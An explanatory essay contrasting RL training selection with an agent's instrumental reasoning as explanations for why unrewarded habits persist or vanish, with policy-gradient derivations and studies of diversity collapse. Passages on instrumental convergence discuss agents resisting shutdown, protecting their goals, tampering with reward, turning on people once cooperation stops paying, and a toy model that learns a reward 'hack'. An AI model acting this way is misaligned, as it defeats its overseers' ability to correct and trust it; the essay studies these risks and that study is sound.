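# Why unrewarded behaviour disappears or persists: training pressure versus an agent's own instrumental reasoning

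## Two ways a behaviour can disappear

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers use this method to turn language models, which begin as text predictors, into assistants and coding agents. The resulting models can have habits that were never rewarded, and people who study AI safety disagree about how long such habits should last. Some expect further training to remove them. Others expect a sufficiently capable system to drop them itself, because they don't help with whatever it is trying to achieve. People tend to merge the two expectations into a general belief that optimisation eliminates useless behaviour, but the expectations rest on different processes, which can have opposite effects on the same habit.

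A coding model might put small jokes in its comments, the notes in a program that people read and the computer ignores. Some months later the jokes are gone. Perhaps the developer trained the model further with a scoring procedure that slightly favoured outputs without jokes, perhaps because graders found them tiresome or shorter files scored better, and many small adjustments made the jokes rarer until they disappeared. This could happen even if the model had no aims. Or perhaps nobody adjusted the model. It now works on larger projects, considers what it is trying to achieve there, judges that a joke would distract the engineer reviewing the code, and leaves the joke out. Someone who saw only the finished code could not tell which had happened.

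### Terms

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that determine what it does with an input. Training changes those numbers through a series of weight updates. With a given set of weights, the model implements a policy, which maps situations to the probabilities of actions. For the coding model, the situation is the request plus the code so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. If the model would joke in a Fortran program, it has that disposition even if no one ever asks it for Fortran. Unrewarded behaviour is any behaviour that does not raise reward, including behaviour that graders penalise, behaviour that makes no difference to the score, and behaviour that never came up in training.

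In training selection, weight updates strengthen some dispositions and weaken others according to the reward that followed the behaviour they produced. An agent reasons instrumentally when it chooses actions as a means to what it already wants. It wants its final goals for their own sake and adopts subgoals because they help achieve them.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as survival and resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that wants to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it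 off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, improving cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources.

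### The two claims compared

The claim about training is that reinforcement learning removes dispositions that do not help a model earn reward. The claim about reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will choose many of the same means once they are good enough at working out consequences. Instrumental convergence predicts that certain behaviour will appear, but by itself it implies nothing about the rest of what an agent does. It can explain why the jokes stop only if the agent also thinks they get in the way of something it wants more.

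The underlying processes differ in four respects.

| | Training selection | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What does the selecting | The training algorithm | The agent |
| Criterion | Reward that followed the behaviour in training | Expected contribution to the agent's final goals |
| When it acts | At weight updates | At decisions, even with the weights fixed |
| What it presupposes | A score, and a way of adjusting weights in response | Goals, and enough foresight to compare outcomes |

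Human self-preservation can come from evolution or from a person's own reasoning. A person may avoid injury because it hurts, an aversion that evolved because ancestors who minded pain left more descendants, whether or not they knew why. The same person may also turn down a ski trip the week before a wedding, having worked out how a broken leg would disrupt it. Similarly, people can have an evolved attachment to living without thinking about what life is for, but even someone who lacked it could reason that they must stay alive to finish their projects. Real cases mix the two, and how much of the human fear of death comes from evolution is open to argument, since newborns have no concept of death and have to learn it. For a related reason, Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests a felt pull of the kind that willpower resists. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax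 return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble.

Training and the model's own reasoning apply different criteria, so one can favour a behaviour that the other opposes. Suppose graders mark down jokes, but the model has come to value amusing the people who read its code as an end in itself. Training then selects against the jokes, while the model's reasoning favours keeping them. If instead graders enjoy the jokes and the model wants only correct code, reward sustains a habit that the model would drop on reflection.

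The timing matters because instrumental convergence is a thesis about test time, when a model runs after training. It concerns how an agent pursues the goals it has by then, not how reward rises during training. Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021) proposed sorting the main arguments about AI risk into claims about training processes and claims about the resulting systems. A reader objected that the line is blurred in practice, because the Go program KataGo keeps training while people use it, and future agents may learn on the job or keep written notes. Ngo agreed that there would be no sharp boundary. The forum post *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* suggests naming the specific property of training or deployment on which an argument relies. Here that property is whether the weights change, so a model that its developers update every night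 undergoes training selection every night, even if they call it deployed.

Unlike instrumental reasoning, training selection would work on a system with no goals and no picture of the future. A training process might produce models that follow rules well but plan badly. Such models could score highly on almost any reward without ever arriving at a convergent subgoal, because they don't reason backwards from ends to means. For the same reason, they would never decide on reflection to stop making jokes.

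### From shared subgoals to no jokes

Bostrom's thesis is that many agents will pursue several shared subgoals, which leaves room for them to do much else. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that a capable agent won't joke in code comments, even though joking there is not one of those subgoals. In Bostrom's own example, most adults in modern societies file tax returns, whatever they want out of life. We cannot infer from this that they do nothing else.

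The argument overlooks final goals. Instrumental convergence is about the means agents use, and Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. For example, he imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. An agent that wanted to put jokes in code as an end in itself might well acquire computers and resist shutdown so that it could keep doing so.

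An agent's goals also leave some choices open. If two comments explain a function equally well and one is funny, wanting correct code does not settle which to write. Bostrom warns that even when we can expect an agent to pursue convergent subgoals, we may not be able to predict its specific actions. To conclude that the agent will stop making jokes, one would have to add that it does not want the jokes for their own sake, that they have a downside by its own standards, that it notices this downside, and that stopping has a smaller downside than continuing. The last premise is far from obvious for a joke of four words.

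### How training can produce a reasoner

Training pressure and instrumental reasoning are distinct processes, but the first can produce the second. On hard tasks, a model that works out consequences will tend to outscore one that does not, so weight updates that favour high scores may strengthen the ability to plan. Evolution similarly produced animals that make their own plans.

Ngo restates instrumental convergence as the thesis that a wide range of training environments will lead to goal-directed behaviour aimed at certain convergent goals. A model could learn some other final goal and infer that survival or resources would serve it. The training algorithm could also instil survival or resources directly as final goals, since models with those goals perform better, and the model would then never need to work out why they are useful. Ngo predicts that agents will acquire final goals of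 self-preservation, resources, knowledge and power if their training environments are rich enough and their objectives hard enough. He bases this prediction on argument rather than experiment, and concedes that researchers know very little about which goals neural networks are likely to acquire.

The two routes look alike from outside as long as survival helps with the task, because an agent that treats survival as an end and an agent that wants to finish its work will both protect themselves. If the work would go better without the agent, only the first would still protect itself.

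Some of the misbehaviour observed so far may owe more to selection than to reasoning. A commenter on the forum post *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* writes that misbehaviour became much more common once developers applied more optimisation, with OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models. The commenter thinks unwanted tendencies survived from pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, and that later training favoured them. If so, the models didn't need to reason their way to misbehaving, although the commenter expects the instrumental arguments to matter more as optimisation grows stronger. This is an interpretation from a discussion thread, and it would take experiments to separate the effects of selection and reasoning.

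The model can also influence its own training, because in reinforcement learning it generates the outputs that graders score. If it decides during training to leave out its jokes, the graders have no jokes to mark down, and a disposition to joke in other circumstances may survive.

### Where the predictions part

Training selection can respond only to what happens in training. If every training task was a short Python script, graders have scored jokes only in short Python scripts. The resulting updates will probably also affect jokes in a Fortran program, because the model uses the same weights there, but no score corrects that side effect. Similarly, if training includes episodes in which a shutdown forfeits reward, it will tend to build resistance to shutdown, though possibly only to that kind. Without such episodes, reward doesn't directly encourage or discourage resistance, so any resistance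 must have another source.

An agent's reasoning is one such source. Ngo notes that agents will not acquire self-improvement as a final goal in an environment where it is impossible, but once deployed they could still infer that it would serve the goals they have. He makes a similar point about reward tampering, or interfering with the mechanism that computes the score. A training algorithm searches locally, in small steps from the current weights, so it is unlikely to find such an elaborate strategy, but an agent that already wanted a high score might think of it.

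Omohundro drew the same contrast for irrational preferences. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy without ending up better off. Evolution and markets put pressure on such flaws only where a competitor is currently exploiting them. Omohundro argued that an AI that examines its own structure will consider every possible vulnerability and have an incentive to remove those it can fix with little enough effort. Bostrom more cautiously argues that an agent loses little by keeping incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of fixing them, if it doesn't expect to meet anyone shrewd enough to exploit them. Foresight therefore widens the range of flaws an agent might correct, but doesn't guarantee that it will correct them.

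Reasoning can also change behaviour abruptly while the weights stay fixed. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi and which cooperates with people while cooperation yields the most decimals. When destroying them would yield more, it turns on them immediately, without further training. For a milder example, a user might tell the coding model that a court will read the source code as evidence. The model stops joking in that file, although no training task ever involved a court, and jokes again in the next program, which is a birthday present for a friend. If weight updates had made the jokes rare everywhere, they would probably have stayed rare in the birthday program until new updates brought them back.

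However, a change in behaviour under fixed weights does not prove that the model is reasoning. Any policy assigns different actions to different situations, and the model may have learned from human writing that jokes do not belong in legal matters. A better test would vary the stakes while keeping the wording nearly constant. If the model reasons about consequences, its joking should change with the stakes, even in cases that no learned association covers, whereas if it relies on surface patterns, its joking should depend on the wording.

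## What reinforcement learning does to behaviour that earns no reward

Developers usually train language models with a policy gradient method, one of a family of algorithms that raise the probability of actions followed by better-than-average reward and lower the probability of the others. In the form given by Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, reduced here to one action a in one situation s, the average update to the weights is

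E[A ∇log π(a|s)]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights so that the logarithm of this probability rises fastest. A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline, which is typically the average reward for the same prompt. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. E is an average over the situations that occur in training and the actions that the current policy takes in them. Situations that never occur and actions that the model never takes contribute nothing.

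In practice the algorithm estimates this average from a small group of answers to each prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that this often happens when a model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

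The grader normally scores the whole answer, so every token (a word or piece of a word) in a successful answer gets the same positive advantage, including the tokens of a joke that had nothing to do with the success. But on average, training doesn't strengthen behaviour just because it appears in successful answers, as the formula shows.

### The push on a single habit

Suppose that in some situation the coding model jokes with probability p. It is easier to follow the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1−p)), which can take any value. A small increase in z raises log p at the rate 1−p and changes log(1−p) at the rate −p. If the average advantage is A₁ when the model jokes and A₀ when it doesn't, the expected update to z is proportional to

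p·A₁·(1−p) + (1−p)·A₀·(−p) = p(1−p)(A₁ − A₀) = p(1−p)Δ

Here Δ is the expected reward with a joke minus the expected reward without one, in the same situation. The baseline cancels out. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a model that gives either good or bad solutions. The sign of Δ determines the direction of the push. The factor p(1−p) is largest when the model jokes half the time and approaches zero when it almost never or almost always jokes.

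Unrewarded behaviour falls into four cases, and only two of them involve a systematic push towards removal.

| Behaviour | Example | Δ | Expected direct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | Graders mark jokes down | Negative | Towards removal |
| Costly | Jokes lengthen the file, and long files lose points | Negative, often slightly | Towards removal |
| Neutral | Jokes make no difference to the score | Zero | None |
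| Never exercised | The model would joke in Fortran, but training contains no Fortran | No samples to estimate it from | None |

The score the grader actually gives determines which behaviour training reinforces, whatever the developer intended. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward learned from their choices can favour endorsing a user's false beliefs. A developer might consider such agreement worthless, but training will still spread it if the learned reward favours it.

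Random grading errors do less damage. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting some of the grader's verdicts. Accuracy improved as long as the grader accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and got worse when the reverse was true. Training with an unreliable grader should therefore still remove jokes, but more slowly, if the grader marks them down only slightly more often than it marks them up.

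Reinforcement learning can also refine a habit instead of removing it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on 9 million puzzle games in which a player had to decide when to abandon a move that had stopped working. At first the models hedged as the players in their training data did. After reinforcement learning, they switched more often where switching helped and less often where it didn't.

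### Neutral behaviour: no push, but plenty of noise

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one prompt. Four succeed and earn 1, and four fail and earn 0, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 without dividing by the standard deviation. The model jokes with probability 0.25, and two of the eight answers contain a joke.

Each joking answer contributes its advantage times 0.75 (that is, 1−p) to the log-odds of joking, and each plain answer contributes its advantage times −0.25. If both jokes are in successful answers, the joking answers contribute 0.75 in total, the two plain successes −0.25 and the four plain failures +0.5. The sum is 1, an average of +0.125 per answer. If both jokes are in failed answers, the average is −0.125, and if one is in a successful answer and the other in a failed one, it is 0.

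When joking has no effect on success, any two of the eight answers are equally likely to be the ones with jokes. Of the 28 possible pairs, 6 consist of two successes, 6 of two failures and 16 of one each. The chances are therefore 3/14, 3/14 and 8/14, and the expected push is

(3/14)(0.125) + (3/14)(−0.125) + (8/14)(0) = 0

Yet in 3 groups out of 14, training makes the joke more likely. This is incidental reinforcement, the strengthening of a behaviour that accompanied success without causing it. Here, training makes the joke less likely by accident just as often, so the two effects cancel out on average, but they may not in a single training run. After an upward step, the next step is equally likely to go up or down from the new level, and the reward does not push p back to 0.25.

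Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene with no effect on survival becomes common or rare by chance. The random steps shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of answers per group, so drift is small in large groups. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that such noise can eventually leave one of several equally good answers with nearly all the probability. A neutral habit can thus disappear or become universal without any pressure for or against it.

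### Costly behaviour: how fast it goes

If the developer deducts points for length, Δ is negative for a joke that makes the file slightly longer and has no compensating benefit. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) describes one common length penalty, in which the reward for a long answer falls steadily as the answer approaches the maximum length.

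Replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe natural selection, is a simple model of what follows. Each type grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference between its own reward and the average. With only two types, joking and not joking, the log-odds of joking change at a constant rate. Suppose they fall by 0.01 per update. Reducing jokes from one answer in five to one in a hundred lowers the log-odds from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, a difference of 3.21, so it takes about 320 updates. Reducing them to one in a thousand takes about 230 more.

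Ordinary policy gradients change rare behaviour more slowly than replicator dynamics do. Language models produce probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of internal scores, one per option, and rescales the results to sum to 1. As Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) explain in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, replicator dynamics arise if each option's internal score changes by its reward at every step, regardless of how often the model chooses that option. Ordinary gradient ascent multiplies this change by the option's current probability. Because the model seldom samples rare behaviour, that behaviour seldom receives a reward score, and training has less to learn from.

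For the joke, this brings back the factor p(1−p). If the log-odds again start by falling 0.01 per update at p = 0.2, they fall at about a sixteenth of that speed by p = 0.01. Reaching 0.01 takes about 1,600 updates instead of 320, and reaching 0.001 takes roughly another 14,500. The same slowdown applies to mistakes. Rad and colleagues calculate that even with a perfect grader, the probability of a bad solution eventually falls only as the inverse square of the number of updates. If the grader sometimes rejects good solutions, the probability falls as the inverse of that number. It doesn't reach exactly zero in either case.

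GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also have the opposite effect, magnifying a tiny penalty. Suppose all eight answers are correct and earn the same reward, except that the two with jokes lose 0.001 for length. Their advantage is −0.00075 before the division and roughly −1.7 after it (somewhat less in practice, because implementations add a small constant to the divisor). By comparison, a failed answer in a group where half succeed gets −1. Once a model has mastered a task, a trivial penalty can therefore become the main thing that training acts on. If the penalty were zero, the group would produce no update.

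### Why correlation with success is not enough

Jokes might accompany success, even without causing it, because the model jokes more often on easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and on those the model succeeds 90% of the time and jokes 40% of the time. On the hard half, it succeeds 10% of the time and jokes 5% of the time. Joking has no effect on success within either half. Across all the answers, though, 81% of those with a joke succeed, against 41% of those without, so the totals alone would wrongly suggest that jokes help.

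The policy gradient does not make this mistake on average, because it compares the options at the point where the model chooses. By then the prompt and the text so far are fixed. If the next token makes no difference to later reward, every option has the same expected advantage, which we can call c. The expected update from that choice is then

c · Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = c · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = c · ∇1 = 0

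where the sum runs over all the options. The probabilities always add up to 1, so an update cannot raise them all, and a push that favours each option equally cancels out. This holds even if c is high because the task is easy, or because the model has already solved the hard part.

A tabular policy stores a separate adjustable number for each action in each situation, so updates for one situation don't change the numbers for another. If a token has no effect on later reward, its expected update is zero, even if it correlates strongly with success. In a neural network, choices share weights. The token's own contribution to the expected update is still zero, but updates from other tokens can change its probability.

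### How a useless behaviour gets reinforced anyway

The jokes and the success may share an earlier cause. Perhaps the model sometimes starts by explaining the problem as a patient teacher would, and in that style it both solves more problems and jokes more. Training makes the style more common because it raises reward. Jokes then become more common overall, although the probability of a joke given the teaching style may not have changed.

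In the experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to apply different strategies to different kinds of problem. The paper argues that when training selects a useful strategy, features that accompany it also become more common, which would explain some of the visible changes that reinforcement learning makes to reasoning. One such feature is backtracking, where a model abandons a line of thought and returns to an earlier step. An observer who counted only backtracks might credit them with an improvement that came from the strategy.

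In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on written examples to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, "Alice" or "Bob". Each question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model chose each name about half the time.

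The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model gave. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The training included no B questions, so it never rewarded refusing them. The model came to refuse every B question because refusing them was part of the same character, Alice, as answering A questions correctly. Training on B instead had the reverse effect. The pattern also appeared when the two characters reasoned in English and Chinese instead of stating their names.

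Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately linked the two behaviours, so their experiment shows that unrewarded behaviour can spread this way, but not how often it does. The result also qualifies the last row of the table, because training can have a large indirect effect on behaviour it never samples.

Shared parameters can have a similar effect without any recognisable character or strategy. An update that makes informal explanations more likely, because they happened to help, may also make jokes more likely by changing weights that contribute to them. An update that favours terse code could equally make jokes rarer. Petrenko and colleagues' general formula for how training changes a model's variety includes terms for this overlap between actions. These terms drop out only under simplifying assumptions, such as that updates for different actions do not overlap.

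The remaining route is sampling noise, which requires neither a shared cause nor shared weights, as the lucky groups in the eight-answer example show. In a large network the routes can also combine, because when one style becomes more likely by chance, so does everything the model tends to do in that style.

### Forces other than reward

Many training methods add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. This gives neutral behaviour an anchor. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of such training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

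π_base(y|x) · exp(βr)

where π_base(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the change from the starting rate is proportional to p(1−p) times the difference between the average of exp(βr) with the behaviour and the average without it. If joking and plain answers have the same distribution of rewards, the difference is zero and the model ends up joking as often as it did at the start.

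A behaviour that leaves the average reward unchanged can still become more common if it makes rewards more variable, because the exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards.

The penalty also stops behaviour that lowers reward from disappearing. Suppose the starting model jokes in 20% of answers and a joke lowers any answer's reward by the same small amount, such that βΔ = −0.5. In the ideal result, the log-odds of joking are 0.5 lower than at the start, so the model jokes in about 13% of answers. Further training to the same objective would not lower that rate. Without the penalty, the same loss of reward would keep pushing the rate towards zero. Developers do not always include the penalty. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments without one.

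Some methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, this bonus pulls the probabilities of any two answers towards each other. It could therefore make a rare joke more common even though the joke doesn't affect the task reward.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which could erode habits that reward does not maintain, but the effect is usually weak at this stage of training. With a learning rate of one millionth, which Wang and colleagues used, and a typical decay coefficient of 0.1, ten thousand updates would shrink a weight by about 0.1% if nothing else changed it. Decay also acts equally on weights that support jokes, correct code or both, so it doesn't single out useless behaviour.

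Rare tokens can also gain or lose probability for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, because of how the software samples answers. The argument that a constant advantage cancels out depends on the algorithm sampling answers with exactly the probabilities it then adjusts. Many systems instead sample only from the most probable tokens, to avoid odd outputs. Wang and colleagues show that a constant positive advantage then pushes the model further towards its common choices, and a constant negative one pushes it away from them. They compared training runs of a 2-billion-parameter model that differed only in how they handled answers that ran past the length limit. Excluding those answers from the update made the model's outputs less varied, while counting them as failures made its outputs more varied. With exact sampling, the runs were indistinguishable.

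Petrenko and colleagues found another such effect in rounding. Many algorithms limit how much a token's probability can change per update. When the software stores the log-probabilities at 16-bit precision, rounding makes increases reach their limit sooner and decreases reach theirs later. This makes it harder for uncommon choices to become common.

### Early strategies that crowd out others

In the calculation for neutral behaviour, joking was a separate choice. The result can change if the model instead chooses between whole ways of answering. Suppose it gives a plain correct answer with probability 0.4, a correct answer with a joke with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so both kinds of correct answer have an advantage of 0.5. But gradient ascent on a softmax multiplies each advantage by the option's probability, so the internal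 score of the plain correct answer rises by 0.2 and that of the joking one by only 0.05, before scaling by the learning rate.

Correct answers with jokes earn the same reward as plain correct answers but start out less common. Training at first makes both more likely, at the expense of wrong answers, but the share of correct answers that contain jokes falls. If answers with jokes had started out more common, that share would rise. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with continuous updates, the more common of two optimal options keeps increasing its lead as long as some other option is worse.

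Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude instead that GRPO on average preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, and that only noise disturbs them. Their conclusion differs because they model learning with a form of replicator dynamics, in which options with equal reward grow by equal proportions. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, simulated GRPO on a softmax over a short list of possible answers, three of them correct. The correct answer that started with the highest probability came to dominate, and when all the answers started equally likely, whichever correct one the early samples happened to favour did. An initial lead therefore seems to grow under ordinary softmax updates, although the simulation leaves out the shared weights of a real language model.

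Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, explored the same dynamics in a toy model in 2026. The toy model had three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. With exact updates, whichever of those two was more likely at the start came to dominate. With updates estimated from samples, runs that began from the same evenly balanced point ended in different places, depending on which actions happened to be sampled early on. Larger groups of samples and a lower learning rate reduced the differences between runs. Geodesic suggests that this could apply to anything that doesn't affect the reward, such as whether a model completes a coding task in a happy or a distressed state.

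An early lead can even delay a switch to an alternative that earns more reward. In another version of the toy model, an honest attempt at a task succeeded 80% of the time, while a "hack" always earned the reward without doing the task. Starting from equal probabilities, the model learned to hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the model learned honest work first and rarely hacked for a while. With enough further training on exact updates, it still switched to the hack, because the hack's Δ was positive throughout. An early lead therefore protects a behaviour lastingly only against alternatives that earn no more. With sampled updates, even this temporary protection sometimes failed early, when the model happened to try the hack and was rewarded for it.

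The toy model also covers motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Geodesic gave it an "aligned" and a "misaligned" way of thinking that performed equally well on the training task but differently elsewhere, and a third that usually failed. Whichever of the two successful ways started out more probable came to dominate. Training scores were the same either way, and the difference appeared only in tests outside training. Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. It proposes giving a model a harmless trait that doesn't affect reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and measuring how often the trait survives training from different starting rates.

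When exploration is limited, a strategy that becomes dominant early in training is harder to displace. If the algorithm draws eight answers per prompt, a strategy with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. Lochab and colleagues conclude that a correct solution gets almost no positive updates, and is unlikely to recover, once its probability falls far below 1/N, where N is the number of answers drawn per prompt. Rare bad habits are also less likely to be corrected, because they are seldom sampled. Rad and colleagues find that the most common wrong answers lose probability fastest, so the remaining errors become more evenly spread. Such training can leave a model with one dominant successful strategy and various rare faults.

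## How far reinforcement learning narrows a language model

Policy gradient training can favour one of several equally good answers just because that answer started out more common or came up early. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse". They have measured it mainly in mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer and assign a reward of 1 or 0. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

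### Measuring narrowing with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is 99.7%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

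Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when k was small, but the originals overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

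With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics questions that the models had solved. The original model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original model could also solve almost all the competition problems that the trained model could. The researchers concluded that RLVR made models find good solutions more reliably without giving them new abilities. A model that instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its original at both small and large k.

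Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@64 in mathematics but lowered it in programming, and starting from a model with more varied outputs mostly prevented the fall. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs, found no crossover. The trained model scored higher at every k (96.3% against 85.7% at k = 256). It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved and missed only one that the starting model did solve.

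### Is the loss due to overtraining?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what this implies. A typical algorithm draws eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is only about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours and make the model lose its rare successes on other problems. Eight answers give only a rough estimate, though. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will occasionally produce a correct answer among the eight, yet its pass@256 is only 92%.

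Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

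They then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. GRPO would not update the model on such a group, but their version gives every failed answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which moves probability from the sampled mistakes to other answers. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems that the model solved more often tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

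Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add almost nothing. Models trained with it matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, but that is only three problems out of 30, and the gain on the other benchmarks was at most 0.4 points. These results are therefore better evidence that training can avoid losing solutions than that it can add many. On one benchmark, pass@1 was lower than with GRPO, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%. The experiments used one training set and models of one size.

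It is harder to tell whether the newly solvable problems reflect new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

In chess, an experimenter can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Controlling every stage let them separate what reinforcement learning changed from what the model had already learned. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes raised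 a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that already had a high probability. In the larger models these effects roughly offset each other, and pass@16 barely changed. Reinforcement learning can thus promote behaviour that was almost absent, and a single pass@k score can hide large changes in both directions.

### Which pretrained habits win

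Pass@k counts how many problems a model solves but doesn't show how many different ways it can solve them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measures this variety using tasks that have several distinct correct solutions, ignoring differences in wording. Training substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) traced such narrowing to pretraining. They trained models from scratch on mathematical text that included three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two styles of code, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers in any format. Within the first epoch, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost exclusively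 in one of these formats, usually TinyGSM. Its accuracy on single attempts rose most during this switch, while pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, declined slightly towards the end of training.

The format a model converged on was not always the one it had used most at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet it converged on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model started with a similar mix of formats but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language, even when it had been their rarest format at the start. The final format therefore depends on more than the initial share of each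 format, which is all that matters in the simplest toy models.

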